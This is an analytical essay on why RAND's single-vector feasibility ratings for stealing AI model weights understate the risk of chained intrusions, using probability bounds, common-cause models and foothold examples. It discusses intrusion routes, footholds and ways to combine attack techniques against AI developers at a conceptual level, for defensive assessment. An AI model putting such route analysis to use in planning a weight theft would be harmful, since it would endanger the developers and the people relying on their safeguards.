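# Why per-vector feasibility ratings understate the risk of combined intrusion routes

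## What does a per-vector feasibility rating measure?

An AI model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that its developer obtains by training it. They encode what the model can do. Someone who copies the weights of a leading model can run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

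As of December 2025, there was no publicly documented and confirmed theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Meta's Llama leaked in 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in 2024, but both companies were already sharing the weights fairly freely, as Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND study, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. With so little record of theft, estimates of the risk rely on expert judgement about what attackers could do.

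RAND organised that judgement by attack vector, a technique an attacker can use, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password. It listed 38 vectors and rated how feasible each one is for five classes of attacker. A real intrusion usually combines several vectors. For example, an intruder might get a password through a deceptive email, use it to enter an internal network, and exploit a software flaw there to reach the server that holds the weights. Each use of a vector is a step, and a complete set of steps from outside the organisation to the stolen weights is a route. A developer wants to know how likely some route is to succeed, but the published ratings cover vectors one at a time. Whether they understate the danger of the routes depends first on what a rating measures, and RAND's definition is odder than one would expect from its five-point scale.

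### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). It defines them by the size of the operation rather than by who is behind it, so a state agency running a cheap, untargeted campaign can fall into a low class.

| Class | RAND's label | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
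| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

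Attackers in each higher class also start with more resources. An amateur has no existing infrastructure, a syndicate has a lot, and an OC4 operation can use a state's legal cover and its ability to intercept communications. The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations such a country cares about most, which can also use infrastructure and access the state has built up over decades.

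The OC3 class includes both a ten-person criminal group and a disgruntled researcher who has little money or hacking skill but already works inside the building. RAND grouped them because defending against either one takes a similar investment, though the defences only partly overlap.

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, mirror the attacker classes. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateurs, an SL3 system can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and an SL4 system can likely thwart "most" standard state operations. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. Each level also has a benchmark, a list of concrete measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for reaching the goal. For example, the SL1 list includes multifactor authentication, the SL3 list includes an insider threat programme, and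 the SL4 list includes a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the weight store.

These definitions are now widely used. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a cross-industry task force, describes its main adversary in RAND's OC5 terms, including the 1,000 people and the billion dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that adopts the goals and principles of RAND's levels but expressly leaves out the benchmarks. That omission matters because the feasibility ratings inform the benchmarks. A developer that adopts only the goals has promised to stop a class of attacker, whatever combination of techniques the attacker uses.

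### How RAND arrived at the scores

The 38 vectors fall into nine categories and range from exploiting unpatched software to military takeover of the premises. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most experts who commented on the vector thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public.

The ratings come from interviews with 32 people. Six were government information security specialists in national security, and six came from the security industry. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND first asked for estimates, then showed the experts tentative scores and invited corrections, and finally held workshops where the experts could debate with one another.

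Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought mistaken. A given score may therefore rest on far fewer than 32 opinions, and a tentative score was presumably more likely to stand if experts didn't comment on it. Because some experts gave ranges or verbal comments instead of numbers, RAND describes the printed scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, roughly averaged and rounded, rather than a mathematical mean. RAND also discarded opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that an attack is infeasible for a class of attacker who has already carried it out.

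Each score stands for a band of probability 20 percentage points wide. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. Five of the 38 rows show the range:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (manipulating people into helping) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding illegitimate access (turning a limited account into a powerful one) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
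| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days (flaws the vendor does not yet know about) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting a trained agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the OC5 column, 20 of the 38 vectors score 5. In the OC1 column, 28 score 1.

In relative terms, the lowest band is the coarsest. A score of 1 covers both a one-in-six chance and a one-in-a-million chance. This matters a great deal when estimating how much a rare technique adds to the total risk, though hardly at all when comparing two strong attacks.

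The experts also largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and weaker attackers, but differed more on physical intrusion, supply chains, human intelligence (recruiting, bribing or planting people), and what OC4 and OC5 operations can do. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that, at the extremes, some experts thought standard industry practice already protects a company against the most capable states, while others thought nothing physically possible would stop them. Nevo thought the evidence clearly ruled out the first view and that the second was somewhat overstated, which still leaves a wide range of possibilities. A single digit in the OC5 column doesn't show this range of opinion. For AI-specific vectors, such as reconstructing a model from its answers, most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible they were.

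### What counts as a success

RAND gave its experts a written definition of the probability they were estimating, so that everyone would answer the same question. Nearly every clause in that definition affects how broadly a reader can apply the estimate.

Each rating applies to a single operation. RAND warns that if many operations of the same class take place, the chance that at least one succeeds will be higher. Converting a rating into a yearly risk would therefore require knowing how many operations a company will face, which the table does not estimate.

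RAND deliberately rates vectors against an easy target, an average technology company with only widely available protections, equivalent to the SL1 benchmark. A rating of 5 for social engineering applies to an OC3 group attacking such a company, and is little help in estimating the odds for a developer with SL3 protections. The exception is a vector that consists of overcoming a specific defence, where RAND assumes that the defence is present. For example, the scores of 1-1-1-2-3 for penetrating physical hardware security apply to a company that has such hardware. Two scores in the same column can therefore apply to differently defended companies, which becomes a problem when they are combined.

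As for the attacker, RAND's definition takes the one most capable of performing the attack within the class. A note under the table puts it differently and speaks of an arbitrary actor from the class against an arbitrary target. The two statements don't match, and the gap is widest at OC3. The person best placed to misuse an existing account there may be an insider, while the actor best placed to find a zero-day is probably a criminal group. If the fuller definition governs, as seems likely since it is the one RAND gave the experts, the OC3 column describes a composite of several attackers and no actual one. (This is one of several conventions that push the scores up, and a later section takes them together.)

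The probability is the chance that the weakness exists at the target, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to go ahead given the cost and the risk. RAND does not report these three factors separately. A score of 2 for military takeover by an OC5 state may well reflect restraint more than limited capability.

Under the second condition, RAND counts an attacker as able to exploit a weakness only if they can also carry out any attacks that must come first. This is the most important detail for combined routes. For example, an attacker has to gain access before expanding it, so an OC2 attacker's score of 3 for expanding illegitimate access, a 40–60% chance, covers both steps.

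This makes the rating close to a marginal probability, which is the chance that a step succeeds, averaged over everything else that might have happened. An intruder who already holds a working account faces a conditional probability, which is the chance that a step succeeds given that another step has succeeded. Suppose an attacker has a 70% chance of getting in, and a 50% chance overall of getting in and then expanding that access. Once the attacker is in, the chance of expanding access is 0.5 divided by 0.7, or about 71%. The table contains only figures of the marginal kind. The 70% is assumed for the example, and readers cannot recover the real figure from RAND's scores.

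Under the last clause, an attack succeeds if carrying it out "directly contributes to the attacker's ability to steal model weights", even if the attacker still needs other vectors to complete the theft. RAND therefore counts running code that brings the attacker closer to the weights, but not running code on a random company device that has no useful permissions.

A rating estimates an attacker's chance of making useful progress through one vector, not the chance of stealing the model. Amateurs score 3 for social engineering, which means that a hobbyist with $1,000 has a roughly even (40–60%) chance of getting something useful, such as an employee's password, at a company with ordinary defences. Similarly, a criminal group's score of 1 for hardware penetration doesn't limit its overall chance of theft, because the group may never need to touch the hardware.

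RAND's summary can encourage the looser reading by stating that, in most cases, vulnerability to just one of the vectors can compromise an organisation's security. The scores cannot support this claim, because a first foothold and a completed theft both count as success. The claim may still be true, particularly where an insider already has most of the access required.

### From ratings to requirements

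RAND used the scores to help decide which protections belong at which security level, not to forecast thefts. A measure against a vector enters at the lowest level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 on that vector. Candidate placement scores 1 up to OC3 and 3 at OC4, so measures against planted employees enter at SL4. A vector counts as infeasible for any class that scores 1 on it, so this rule treats a chance of up to 20% as no reason to require a defence.

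Applied to the printed table, the rule adds ten vectors at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one, military takeover, at SL5. On the threshold alone, then, the step from resisting ordinary state operations to resisting the world's most formidable ones would add only the risk of military takeover. The rule depends only on whether a score exceeds 1, so the rise in candidate placement's score from 3 at OC4 to 5 at OC5 does not affect which vectors are added.

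There is a small muddle in RAND's count of the vectors that separate states from everyone else. The text gives eight that score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. The printed table has nine:

- intentional backdoors in access control products
- model extraction (inferring weights from a model's answers)
- side-channel attacks, which read signals that equipment leaks
- evading physical access controls
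- penetrating hardware security
- armed break-in
- military takeover
- candidate placement
- organisational leverage, such as using an investment to force access

Eight of these pass the threshold at OC4, and only military takeover passes later, at OC5. This may be where the figure of eight came from. The figure in the summary is "about a dozen". The difference matters little, but the table is the better source for anyone reusing the count.

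The definition rates each technique against a company that has taken no special precautions. This is useful for choosing defences because it shows where protection is needed. But it makes the scores a poor guide to the risk that remains once the protection is in place, since they describe the company before it acted. The threshold raises a separate problem. It excuses an SL3 developer from specific measures against nine techniques, each judged alone, even though each could have a nearly one in five chance of success. The rule takes no account of the combined risk from several such techniques.

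Besides applying the rule, RAND considered how security measures interact and the need for defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. It set the benchmarks through repeated consultation rather than by formula. The SL3 list, for example, requires two independent security layers, which isn't aimed at any single vector. Without this kind of judgement, the SL5 benchmark would hardly differ from the SL4 one.

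### Techniques and operations

At the end of its chapter on attack vectors, RAND lists what rating them in isolation fails to capture, including an attacker's ability "to creatively string these attack vectors together". RAND adds that explicit analysis of that ability is beyond the chapter's scope and influences the security levels only indirectly, through the interviewed experts' assessments and recommendations.

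So combinations enter RAND's framework when experts judged whether a proposed list of measures would be sufficient. Some of those experts had spent their careers on offensive and defensive operations, and presumably considered whole intrusions, but outsiders can't see how much weight they gave them. A reader can check a vector's score against the threshold, but can't similarly check whether a benchmark allows enough for attackers who combine techniques.

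RAND also gives reasons to think the threat may be greater than its assessment implies. The experts probably do not know of every vector, and most highly resourced state operations never become public. Outsiders tend to price an attack at its full development cost, but a state that already has the tools pays much less to reuse them. RAND makes its concession about stringing vectors together separately, after this list, and does not claim there that the omission makes its ratings too low.

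Two years later, RAND distinguished vectors from intrusions more plainly in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extends the framework from weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. The report lists 44 vectors in the same nine categories, 38 of them from the earlier work, and keeps the definitions of the operational capacities and security levels unchanged. It describes vectors as "individual techniques, not complete operations" and says that a real campaign will typically chain several from different categories, in sequence or in parallel. The same technique can also be a complete route to one asset but only a small part of a route to another. The report notes that many vectors, such as visual and audio surveillance, matter to weight security only as one step in a far more complicated operation, whereas a glimpse of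 a whiteboard can be enough to steal an idea.

The newer scores still cover one vector at a time, and they may not measure the same thing as the older ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts to answer yes or no on whether each vector was feasible, then aggregated the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score therefore seems to reflect how many experts thought an attack feasible rather than how likely it is to work. If all 20 believed that an attack had a 30% chance of working and called that feasible, it would get the top score, whereas RAND's 2024 scale would give it a 2. The individual scores are also unavailable for comparison. The text refers readers to an appendix for them, but that appendix covers dividing information into compartments and has no table of scores.

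## What do single-vector ratings imply about several vectors together?

Since the newer scores are unavailable, anyone estimating the risk of a combined intrusion has to start from RAND's 2024 table. They need the chance that at least one technique succeeds if the attacker can choose among several and any of them would help, or the chance that all the steps succeed if the route requires every one.

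Both are easy to calculate when the events are independent, meaning that learning whether one happened doesn't change the odds of another. The chance that all succeed is the product of the separate chances. For the chance that at least one succeeds, it is simplest to work out the chance that everything fails and subtract it from one:

- All succeed: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- At least one succeeds: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

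Nevo and colleagues at RAND give criminal groups and insiders (OC3) a score of 1 on nine vectors, which their threshold treats as infeasible. If each vector has a 10% chance of success, the middle of the band for that score, the chance that all nine fail is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 61%, even though each is rated infeasible on its own.

However, RAND's ratings count a useful step as success, so a criminal group that gets past the door locks may still be a long way from the weights. The 10% is also only an assumption, and surely far too high for a military takeover by a criminal group. The calculation also supposes that one operation tries all nine techniques, each at the full strength its rating assumes, with a total of ten people and $1 million.

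### Bounds without independence

Without independence, the separate chances still limit the combined one. The limits are known as the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935:

- The chance that at least one event happens is no lower than the largest single chance, and no higher than the sum of the chances (or 100%, if the sum is more).
- The chance that all n events happen is no higher than the smallest single chance, and no lower than the sum of the chances minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative.

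If each of the nine vectors has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds can be anywhere from 10% to 90%. It is 10% if all nine succeed in the same operations, for example because one operation in ten has people who can carry out every vector and the other nine have people who can carry out none. It is 90% if no two vectors ever succeed in the same operation.

| Chance for each of the nine vectors | At least one succeeds, if independent | At least one succeeds, under any dependence |
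|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.6% | 1–9% |
| 10% | 61% | 10–90% |
| 20% | 87% | 20–100% |

All three rows are consistent with nine scores of 1. Not knowing where a vector falls within the lowest band therefore adds about as much uncertainty to the combined risk as not knowing how the vectors depend on each other.

The bounds are equally wide for routes that need every step to succeed. If three required steps each have a 50% chance, the chance that all succeed is 12.5% if they are independent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and could be anything from 0 to 50% otherwise. The bounds are narrower when the chances are high and the steps few. OC3 attackers score 5, or more than 80%, on both social engineering and expanding illegitimate access. If each chance is exactly 80%, the chance that both succeed is between 60% and 80%, however the steps depend on each other. With five such steps, the lower bound falls to zero.

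RAND's ratings sometimes give the combined probability directly, because they already include the attacks that must come first. In the earlier example, the attacker has a 70% chance of getting in and a 50% rating for expanding access, so the chance of doing both is 50%, the top of the Fréchet range. Multiplying the two figures would count the break-in twice and give 35%. Multiplying RAND's ratings along a route can therefore understate the chance of success even if the ratings are right.

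### Repeated operations

The rule for "at least one succeeds" also applies when many attackers try the same kind of operation. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A company that seems fairly safe based on a single rating could expect a successful intrusion within a few years if it faces several such operations a year.

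However, ten attempts on the same company are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the 5% is an average across companies, half of which have a weakness that gives each attempt a 10% chance of success and half of which have none. Ten attempts would then succeed at least once against 65% of the weak companies and none of the others, or 33% overall. In the extreme case, one company in 20 has a weakness that every attacker finds and the rest have none, so the chance of at least one success is 5% whether there are ten attempts or one.

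Attackers also learn from each other's successes. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, point out that once someone discovers a security hole, intruders may exploit it intensively until the owner fixes it. They suggest measuring the time to the first successful intrusion separately from what follows. A yearly risk calculated by assuming that attempts are independent is therefore a better guide to whether a company will have a first break-in than to how many it will have.

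### Skilled attackers and shared defences

Even when getting past one barrier gives the attacker no password or access that helps at the next, success at one can be correlated with success at another. One reason is that attackers differ in skill, so a group that can defeat one barrier is probably better than average at defeating others. Skill varies particularly widely within RAND's OC3 class.

The same few administrators may also configure several defences, which may run on the same software or come from the same supplier. RAND's ratings assume a company with only SL1 protections, which include single sign-on, where one login gives staff access to many services. RAND also advises companies at that level to rely on existing security products rather than build their own. This is sensible advice, but a flaw in a popular product then weakens every defence that depends on it, at every company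 that bought it. A skilled attacker and a shared flaw are each a common cause, a single fact that makes several defences fail together.

A short derivation shows how large the effect is. Suppose a particular attacker faces two barriers and has an independent chance p of getting past each, so the chance of getting past both is p². The defender doesn't know which attacker will turn up, so they have to average over all of them. If E denotes this average, the chance that an attacker gets past both barriers is E[p²], whereas multiplying the average chances for the two barriers gives E[p]².

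The variance of p, which measures how much attackers differ, is the average squared distance from the mean:

Var(p) = E[(p − E[p])²] = E[p²] − 2E[p]² + E[p]² = E[p²] − E[p]²

Rearranging gives:

E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p)

A variance can't be negative, so multiplying the averages gives too low a figure unless all attackers are equally good.

Suppose half of attackers beat each of two barriers with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average is 0.4, and squaring it gives a 16% chance that both barriers fall. The true chance is the average of 0.7² and 0.1², which is 25%. The difference of nine percentage points is the variance of that probability across attackers, 0.3².

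In this example, breaching the first barrier is evidence of the intruder's skill. Before the attack, the defender gives even odds that the intruder is skilled. Once the first barrier has fallen, the odds are seven to one, and the chance that the second barrier falls rises from 40% to 62.5%, even though the intruder has gained nothing that helps at the second barrier.

The chance of beating at least one barrier moves the other way. It would be 64% under independence (1 − 0.6²), but is only 55% here, because the successes bunch together in the hands of the skilled half. In relative terms, both errors are larger with three barriers than with two, and larger still with five:

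| Barriers | All fall, if independent | All fall, mixed attackers | At least one falls, if independent | At least one falls, mixed attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 64% | 55% |
| 3 | 6% | 17% | 78% | 62% |
| 5 | 1% | 8% | 92% | 70% |

A shared cause of this kind raises the risk from chains, where the attacker needs every step to work, and lowers the risk from alternatives, where one is enough. The attacker needs only one of the nine low-rated vectors to work, so the 61% figure is too high if the same few groups are good at most of them.

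Real intrusions involve both, because an attacker can choose among several routes and each route is a chain. Which effect is larger depends on the numbers. Suppose the mix of attackers is the same as before and each route has two barriers of its own. With two routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 29% under independence and 38% with mixed attackers. With ten routes, it is 83% under independence and 55% with mixed attackers. Assuming independence gives the lower figure for two or three routes and the higher figure for four or more. Ignoring dependence is therefore most likely to understate the risk for a target with few routes and many barriers on each, which is roughly what a developer trying to defend itself well aims for.

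Under the fuller version of RAND's definition, the scores describe the most capable attacker in each class. On that reading, attackers within a column vary less in skill, but companies still vary, and this has the same effect on the arithmetic as differences in attacker skill.

### Diversity in software and in security

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. City St George's, University of London, dates the interest in multiple versions of software to the 1980s, when engineers needed very reliable programs and found it extremely difficult to make any single one reliable enough. One possible solution was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and compare their outputs as they ran. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses.

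The failures turned out not to be independent. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in 1985, using the same mathematics as for the two barriers above. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and separate teams tend to go wrong on the same hard ones. Hard inputs correspond to skilled attackers, and the variance in difficulty adds to the chance that both versions fail. The review *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concludes that the assumption of independence is untenable and that the actual degree of dependence is hard to assess. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini describe, multi-version systems were still a lot more reliable on average than single versions, though much less reliable than they would have been if failures were independent.

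Littlewood and Miller later found a more hopeful result for teams that use deliberately different methods. Such teams may find different inputs hard, so a covariance replaces the variance. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together and, unlike variance, can be negative. In principle, two versions can therefore fail together less often than independence would imply.

Littlewood and Strigini carried this over to security, using the example of two intrusion detection systems that watch the same network. Let Q_A and Q_B be the average chances that systems A and B miss an attack, and let θ_A and θ_B be their chances of missing one particular attack. Then:

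P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The formula for two equal barriers is the special case in which θ_A and θ_B are identical.

Suppose half of attacks use stolen passwords and half use software flaws. System A misses 10% of the password attacks and 50% of the software attacks, while system B misses 50% and 10%. Each system misses 30% on average, and multiplying those averages gives 9%. But only 5% of attacks of each kind get past both systems (0.1 × 0.5), so the covariance is 5% − 9%, or −4 percentage points. If B had the same weaknesses as A, 1% of password attacks and 25% of software attacks would get past both, an average of 13%, and the covariance would be +4 points.

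So the two best products don't necessarily make the best pair. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors by type of attack, partly because this gives a tighter limit on the chance that both miss, without assuming independence. Within each type, that chance can't exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. For the complementary pair, the smaller rate is 10% for both types, so the overall chance is at most 10%. From the averages alone, one could conclude only that it is at most 30%. RAND's ratings could benefit from separate OC3 scores for insiders and for criminal groups. This would remove one source of hidden dependence, and a reader could work out the chance that a route succeeds for each kind of attacker before averaging.

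Attackers can also change how often they use each kind of attack. The 13% figure for the pair with shared weaknesses applies only if half of attacks use passwords. An attacker who knows about the weakness will use software flaws every time and get past both systems 25% of the time. Switching doesn't help against the complementary pair. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for deliberately designing layers to complement each other, so that each is especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others.

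They also use the internet's 13 root name servers, the machines at the top of its address system, to show how the same arrangement can be strong against one attack and useless against another. An attacker who must guess a separate password for each server needs about 13 times the effort. If all 13 run software with the same hidden flaw, the extra effort is minimal. If corrupting one server is enough to subvert the whole set, having 13 gives the attacker more places to start. A single figure for one server's strength would not distinguish these cases. A developer that keeps weights on several servers faces a simple form of this last problem, since a thief needs only one copy.

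### Two tools from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate how often supposedly separate safeguards fail together, usually with little data. One of their tools is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, called β, comes from causes that disable all the similar components at once, and treats the remaining failures as independent. If each of two components fails with probability Q, then approximately:

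P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

This applies to security if a barrier counts as failing when an attacker gets past it. With two barriers that each fail 1% of the time and a β of 10%, both fail about 0.11% of the time, eleven times the 0.01% expected if they were independent. With two weak barriers that each fail 40% of the time, the same β raises the chance that both fail only from 16% to about 17%. Shared causes therefore raise the risk by the largest factor when the defences are strong. They also limit the benefit of a second layer, since with a β of 10%, adding an identical barrier cuts the risk by at most a factor of ten, however strong the barriers are.

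The other tool deals with human error. Swain and Guttmann's 1980 draft handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out five levels of dependence between one task and the next. If k is the chance of failing the second task considered alone, its chance of failure after a failed first task is:

| Dependence | Formula | k = 1% | k = 10% | k = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 10% | 50% |
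| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 6% | 15% | 53% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 15% | 23% | 57% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 51% | 55% | 75% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three middle levels move k about 5%, 15% and 50% of the way to certainty. The analyst picks a level by judging how close the tasks are in time, place and function, and how similar the people are. Swain and Guttmann advise choosing the higher level when in doubt.

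In one of their examples, three tasks have error rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5%, with low dependence between the first two and high dependence between the last two. The chance of failing all three is about 2.7 in 100,000. Multiplying the basic rates gives 1.5 in 100 million, which is nearly 1,800 times lower and, in their view, unbelievably low for most human activities. Accounting for dependence changes the result far less when the events are likely. For the intrusion that needs three steps, each with a 50% chance of success, high dependence between successive steps raises the overall chance from 12.5% to 28%, and low dependence raises it only to 14%.

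These levels look more precise than they are. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) note that the values had no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. (THERP is the handbook's method.) Yang and Park tried to measure dependence directly from errors student operators made while starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated that a first failure raised the chance of a second by 20% to 100% of the remaining distance to certainty. Each estimate rests on one or two trials in which both actions failed, and a pair that never failed together would have scored zero, so these eight estimates are probably higher than is typical. Still, they vary so widely that there is little reason to trust any fixed percentage.

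Both tools are even less reliable against an adversary. Engineers estimate β from records of equipment that failed by accident, and there is no comparable record of weight thefts. Even a good record of accidents could mislead, because an attacker who needs to get past two barriers has every reason to look first for a login system or administrator that both share. The relevant β then depends less on the equipment than on how well the attacker can find and use the shared part, so it probably rises from OC1 to OC5.

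The graded formulas were built for operators who make honest mistakes, usually while following a procedure. The stated main purpose of the final edition, *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), is to assess human errors that affect safety equipment. Swain and Guttmann let only the immediately preceding task influence the next one, whereas a password stolen at the start of an intrusion may matter several steps later. They also consider only positive dependence, in which one failure makes another more likely. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, contrast this with the full range of dependence, which includes cases where an error leads to a later success. Similarly, in an intrusion, a breach that sets off an alarm can make every later barrier harder to pass.

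Some security specialists conclude that probabilities don't suit deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, because the attacker is uncertain about the system and the system's owner is uncertain about the attacker. They value probabilities mainly for comparing designs and exposing assumptions, and accept that statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. That last limit applies to the OC5 column, where a fixed β or dependence level would be little more than a guess.

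Swain and Guttmann themselves set the formulas aside when they understood how one failure led to another. In one case, a technician checks the calibration of three instruments with test equipment that may be set up incorrectly. If the technician had a separate 1% chance of getting each instrument wrong, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But a single setup mistake, which they also put at 1%, throws off all three. They judged that nine times out of ten the technician would become suspicious when the second instrument also seemed to need adjusting. The chance that all three end up wrong is then 1% × 10%, or one in 1,000.

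The NRC has since based a newer method, IDHEAS, on this kind of reasoning. The analyst works out how the first error changes the conditions for the second, such as the time available, and recalculates the chance of failure under those conditions instead of choosing a fixed level of dependence. Similarly, an analyst studying an intrusion can ask what the attacker has gained after each successful step and how much easier that makes the next one.

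## How does one successful step make the next one cheaper?

A successful step often leaves the attacker with something they can use again, such as a working password or a copy of the company's source code. Anything of this kind is a foothold. Footholds differ in which later steps they help with and in how long they last:

| What the attacker keeps | Later steps it makes easier | How long it lasts |
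|---|---|---|
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | Logging in to other systems, turning a limited account into a powerful one | Until they expire or the owner revokes them |
| Network position, such as control of a machine inside the company | Reaching servers that outsiders can't contact, exploiting unpatched internal software, eavesdropping | Until the defender finds the intruder and cleans the machine |
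| Knowledge of the target, such as source code or staff roles | Choosing whom to deceive, finding flaws, locating the weights | Until the target changes |
| Trusted identity, such as a supplier's account or a signing key | Entering partner companies, passing off malicious software as genuine | Until others stop trusting it |
| Reusable tools, such as code that exploits a flaw | Repeating the step against other machines or companies | Until vendors fix the flaw and owners install the fix |

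Credentials range from login tokens that expire within hours to keys that nobody has changed for years. An owner can change a stolen password in a minute, but only after learning of the theft. An intruder's position in the network can also last a long time. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats, the long-running intrusions typical of states, go undiscovered for years. Knowledge is the hardest to take back, because a company can't easily change how its systems fit together or which of its staff handle the weights.

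Attackers can also buy footholds from others. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google found some criminal groups now concentrate on getting in, then pass the access to other groups that resell it. RAND's ratings apply to one operation with its own people and budget, but a buyer with $10,000 might start from a foothold that a larger group spent far more to gain. AI agents can also build on access that earlier agents gained, as a later section describes.

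### How a foothold changes the odds

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of gaining a foothold in a company's network. With the foothold, they have a 60% chance of taking over an administrator's account. Without it, they have a 5% chance. The marginal probability of taking over the account is the average of the two cases, weighted by how often each occurs:

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.06 + 0.045 = 10.5%

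Both steps succeed 6% of the time (0.1 × 0.6), because an attacker who gains the foothold has a 60% chance of taking the account. That is nearly six times the estimate of about 1% that an analyst might get by multiplying the marginal figures, 10% for the foothold and 10.5% for the account. Each step would score 1 on RAND's scale, which counts as infeasible under RAND's threshold.

The size of the error has a simple formula. Let F be the foothold and S the later step:

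P(F and S) / (P(F) × P(S)) = P(S given F) / P(S)

In the example this is 0.6 / 0.105, or about 5.7. If the 60% and 5% stay the same, the error depends on how often the attacker gains the foothold:

| Chance of foothold | Marginal chance of later step | Both succeed | Product of the marginals | Understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 10.8 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 6% | 1.1% | 5.7 |
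| 50% | 32.5% | 30% | 16% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 54.5% | 54% | 49% | 1.1 |

Multiplying the ratings for separate steps causes little error when footholds are common, because the next step's rating across all attackers then mostly reflects those who already have one. The error is largest when footholds are rare, as a well-defended developer hopes they are.

The chance of the whole intrusion depends on whether the attacker needs the foothold for anything else. If they also need it to send the weights out, for example, both steps are necessary and the chance is 6%. If the administrator's account is enough by itself, the chance is 10.5%, because it doesn't matter how the attacker got it. RAND's rating for the later step would be close to 10.5%, because it allows for attacks that come first. Using that rating for the whole route would therefore be about right when the account is enough and somewhat too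 high when the foothold is also needed. Multiplying the two ratings gives a figure that is far too low in both cases.

The same numbers help in choosing between defences. Halving the chance of a foothold lowers the chance that the attacker takes over the account from 10.5% to about 7.8%. Making the takeover impossible without a foothold lowers it to 6%. Making the foothold useless for the takeover, for example by keeping administrators' credentials off the part of the network where intruders are likely to land, lowers it to 5%. The last change lowers the risk most in this example, but all three leave both scores at 1.

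Breaking the link between the two steps works because the dependence is causal: the first step makes the second easier. If the steps went together only because of a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, revoking a stolen password would not make the later step any harder for a skilled intruder. Causal dependence also gives a defender a reason to act quickly, because once they discover an intruder with a foothold, the later step has a 60% chance of succeeding, whatever the marginal figure was.

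### Several routes from one foothold

A foothold can also save money. Suppose a criminal group spends $600,000 on an attempt to gain one, with a 50% chance of success. From there, two routes lead to the weights, one through backup copies and one through an engineer's account. Each costs another $200,000 and has a 40% chance of success, independent of the other.

Either route on its own costs $800,000 and has a 20% chance of success (0.5 × 0.4). A group with RAND's OC3 budget of $1 million could apparently afford only one. But if the attempt on the backups fails, the group still has its foothold, and trying the engineer's account costs only the remaining $200,000. For at most $1 million, the group gets a chance of:

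0.5 × (1 − 0.6²) = 32%

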